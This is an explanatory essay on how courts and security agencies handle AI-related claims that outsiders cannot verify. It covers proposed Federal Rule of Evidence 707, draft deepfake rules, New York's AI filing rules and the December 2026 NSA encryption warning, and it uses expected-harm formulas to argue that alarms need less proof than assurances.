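Suppose a camera records a robbery, and a facial recognition program matches the robber to a man in a police database. If prosecutors call an expert in comparing faces, Rule 702 applies. Before the jury hears the expert's opinion, the judge must find it more likely than not that the opinion rests on enough data and a reliable method. But prosecutors might instead call the officer who ran the program. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, explains that Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply to such a witness, who merely "pressed the button".

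The defence can't cross-examine a face-matching program, and an officer who presents its result may be unable to answer important questions about its reliability. If the program wrongly matches one face in 100,000, a search of two million faces will produce about 20 wrong matches, whether or not the culprit is in the database. An expert should be able to tell the jury this, but an officer with no training in the software may not know the error rate or how many faces were searched.

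The committee proposed a new Rule 707 in August 2025 to close this gap. Under the rule, machine output offered without an expert would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony.

| Requirement | In the robbery case |
|---|---|
| The evidence helps the judge or jury | Does the match add to what jurors can see for themselves? |
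| It rests on sufficient facts or data | Is the camera image sharp enough? |
| It comes from reliable principles and methods | How often does the program match the wrong person? |
| The method was reliably applied to this case | Did the officer use the settings that testers had used? |

In its draft note on the rule, the committee suggests that judges consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the tests resembled the case at hand, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result. But a party could overcome this by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes.

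### Objections to Rule 707

By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. According to Lexvisio (2026), critics expected the rule to cause excessive "satellite litigation", in which the parties fight over the evidence instead of the case.

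Others objected to applying a test written for people to machines. One submission in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) urged the committee to write standards for machines so that readers wouldn't have to translate the vocabulary of human experts. But with separate standards, the same AI output would face one test if an expert presented it and another if no expert did, and lawyers would pick the easier route.

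The Department of Justice said that the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could already require an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that infers relationships from the messages. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge today could admit such an inference through an ordinary witness, without Rule 702 scrutiny. The two sides have opposite interests, since prosecutors would often be offering this evidence and defenders challenging it. But the defenders gave examples, and a gap in the rules matters even if few people have used it yet.

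WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the rule, despite its laudable aims, would let in more unreliable testimony. The worry is reasonable, because a rule that describes how to admit AI output without an expert may encourage lawyers to try. The committee responded with a revised draft that would ordinarily require an expert to explain to the judge how the system works, with other proof allowed only in exceptional circumstances. However, the expert would not have to appear before the jury, so jurors might still see the output with nobody there to question about it.

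### How the proposal stalled

The committee preferred this revised draft at its 7 May 2026 meeting but chose not to publish it for comment. Members agreed unanimously to discuss it with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn. In June the proposal went to the committee's parent body for information only. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the October conference as a chance to decide whether the courts needed any new AI rules.

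Soon after the conference, scheduled for 15 October, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the proposal, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. They worried about the burden on lawyers, the slowness of rulemaking compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI. Before the conference, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had put any version of the rule more than three years from taking effect.

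Without the rule, a program's opinion can face a lower bar than the same opinion from a person. The drafters of the older rules created this gap unintentionally, because they assumed that opinions come from witnesses. A judge can still insist on an expert, but only if the judge or the defence notices the problem. Ontario is moving faster. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's rules committee expected to have text on AI evidence and deepfakes in November.

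### Recordings that might be fake

The American committee also drafted a rule on deepfakes, realistic recordings or images made by AI. At present, a party who offers a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from a witness who recognises the people in it is usually enough. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who calls the video fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering it would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely genuine than not.

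The committee is holding this draft in reserve because few judges have met the problem. In a survey, only 15 of 931 federal judges said they had dealt with a deepfake challenge. But a deepfake that fooled everyone would not have been challenged, so the survey would have missed it. In one case from the survey responses, a defendant had fabricated audiovisual evidence that got another person indicted, and the issue came up only when the fabricator was sentenced for obstruction of justice. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta expect deepfakes to cause difficulties for the courts. If deepfakes are that hard to detect, an honest party may struggle even to get past the first step, as the Justice Department pointed out.

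### Training and checklists in New York

Courts also have to deal with lawyers who use AI to write their filings, sometimes with citations to cases that don't exist. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines New York's response through the state courts' rules and policies and guidance from bar associations. Williams works for those courts. These institutions repeatedly ask for evidence that nobody has, such as error rates and lists of tools that lawyers should not use. Without it, they require training, checklists and human review.

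Under a model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, anyone who files a document written with AI must understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" and carefully review the result. Whether careful review is enough depends on three quantities that Williams takes from risk analysis:

expected harm = chance of an error × harm if it gets through × chance that the reviewer misses it

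Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake in 10% of documents. If reviewers catch nine in ten of these mistakes, 1% of filed documents will contain one. If they catch half, 5% will. In both cases, the lawyers could complete the same training and sign the same certificate. Williams found studies of how often particular tools fail, but the studies didn't grade how serious the errors were or measure how easily people notice them.

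Review also works much better for some errors than for others. A lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. But if the tool has left out the controlling decision, the lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research.

According to the record Williams studied, legal aid programmes should track their own error rates, though they have the fewest resources to do so. A small office that checked 30 documents and found no serious mistakes could still be using a tool that makes them in almost 10% of documents. The court system's technology division approves tools for staff, but its approval means only that a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a given task.

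The study analyses documents, so it can't show how many errors the training and checklists prevent. They probably prevent some, especially invented citations. Williams criticises courts for treating these procedures as sufficient without knowing how much they achieve. A central body that tested each tool on common legal tasks could give every lawyer in the state better figures than any of them could collect alone.

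### The cryptography warning of 2 December 2026

Security agencies faced a more urgent version of the problem when AI companies brought them findings that the companies could not safely publish. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

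The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, such as the lattice-based standards. It told them to find and remove several methods that the government had not approved for such networks, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken those methods. For systems that operators can't upgrade yet, it suggested larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA.

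As far as the public knows, only the companies and the government had seen the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI*, notes that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms at risk. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published its papers on lattice cryptography after sharing the results with the government and a panel of outside cryptographers, so many people wondered whether the warning was about those results. Britain's cybersecurity agency said the unpublished discoveries were separate, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

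Outside experts had little evidence to examine. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that they said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should adopt the new algorithms quickly anyway. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft issued a joint statement supporting the government's advice, but it added no evidence that outsiders could check.

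The experts could doubt the alarm and still recommend the precaution because the case for switching was already good. A presidential order in June had told agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant methods by 2030 for keys and 2031 for digital signatures. The NSA also says that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now in order to read them later. A message sent before the switch is therefore at risk if

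years it must stay secret + years until the switch > years until a working attack

If diplomats' messages must stay secret for 15 years and the switch takes four, an attack that arrives at any time in the next 19 years will expose some of them. Switching two years sooner would protect two more years of messages, even if the attack is more than a decade away.

### Why an alarm can need less proof than an assurance

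The agencies asked people to act on a claim that outsiders could not verify, and the company with the Alzheimer's drug is asking the FDA to do the same. But the company wants the FDA to remove a protection, unlike the NSA, which wanted operators to add one.

The threshold formula from drug approval shows how much this matters. Suppose switching early wastes 1 unit if the alarm is false and prevents a net loss of 50 if it is true. Switching is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 1 in 51 chance of being true, or about 2%. Suppose instead that a company says its product is safe, and that dropping a safety check on it would save 1 unit if the company is right and lose 50 if it is wrong. Dropping the check is worthwhile only if the company has more than a 50 in 51 chance of being right, or about 98%.

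Weak evidence can be enough to act on an alarm but not to rely on an assurance. If a report triples the odds that a claim is true, an alarm that had a 1% chance of being correct now has about a 3% chance, which is above the threshold for acting on it. An assurance would go from 90% to about 96%, which is still below the threshold for relying on it.

These thresholds depend on how burdensome the response would be, so calling a claim an alarm doesn't lower the standard of evidence. The same claim can justify a minor response but fall far short of justifying a drastic one.

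| Unverified claim | Action | Cost if the claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI has weakened some encryption | Replace it sooner | Money spent early |
| AI has weakened some encryption | Shut down online banking until it is replaced | Enormous disruption |
| A program has matched a suspect's face | Check the suspect's alibi | A few hours of police time |
| A program has matched a suspect's face | Convict the suspect | An innocent person in prison |
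| A simulation shows that a drug works | Run a trial | Money and volunteers' time |
| A simulation shows that a drug works | Sell it without a trial | Patients take a useless or harmful drug |

A precaution also needs less proof if people can reverse it, as the World Health Organization could when it paused its hydroxychloroquine trial. Changing encryption is harder to undo because some equipment keeps the same protection for its whole working life. The NSA therefore wants operators to build in "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap algorithms quickly. Many systems can also run an old and a new method together, which protects users if the new one has a flaw because an attacker has to break both.

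In their statement of 2 December, the agencies also said there was no immediate and widespread threat, which outsiders could not check either. That assurance was a fair reason not to shut down online banking, but a bank that postponed the switch because of it would be giving up a protection on the agencies' word.

### What false alarms and secrecy cost

A false alarm does harm beyond the unnecessary precaution itself. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) describes rumours that had alarmed the AI industry and the stock market. Its headline overstates what the agencies said, and readers who later learn this may take the next warning less seriously. If a false alarm does 1 unit of direct harm and 4 more by slowing people's response to the next warning, the bar in the example rises from about 2% to 9%. Security staff who rush to change their encryption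 also have less time for ordinary weaknesses that attackers are already using.

AI could make this worse by producing convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. Even if an agency acted only on alarms with cheap remedies, the combined cost would be high. The evidence rules committee addressed a similar problem in its deepfake draft, under which a party would have to offer some evidence that a video is fake before the court had to investigate. Security agencies could ask the same of companies that report flaws, and the NSA may well have done so in private.

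Secrecy has a good justification here, because a published attack could help criminals before anyone had replaced the weak systems. But it also prevents outsiders from telling a serious discovery from a minor one. AI companies may benefit when people believe their models are powerful enough to worry the NSA. The agency also has its own interests, since it both spies on foreign communications and protects American ones. It once promoted a random number generator that many cryptographers suspected of containing a back door, and in 2013 the US standards agency advised people to stop using the generator.

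A company can sometimes prove that it has an attack without revealing how the attack works. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a large number. If outsiders choose a large number that nobody has been able to factor and the company returns the two primes, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them. This works only if the attack is already practical. For a theoretical weakness, the company could show its work in confidence to independent cryptographers, who would publish their view of how serious the weakness is, much as Anthropic's outside panel did for the lattice results.
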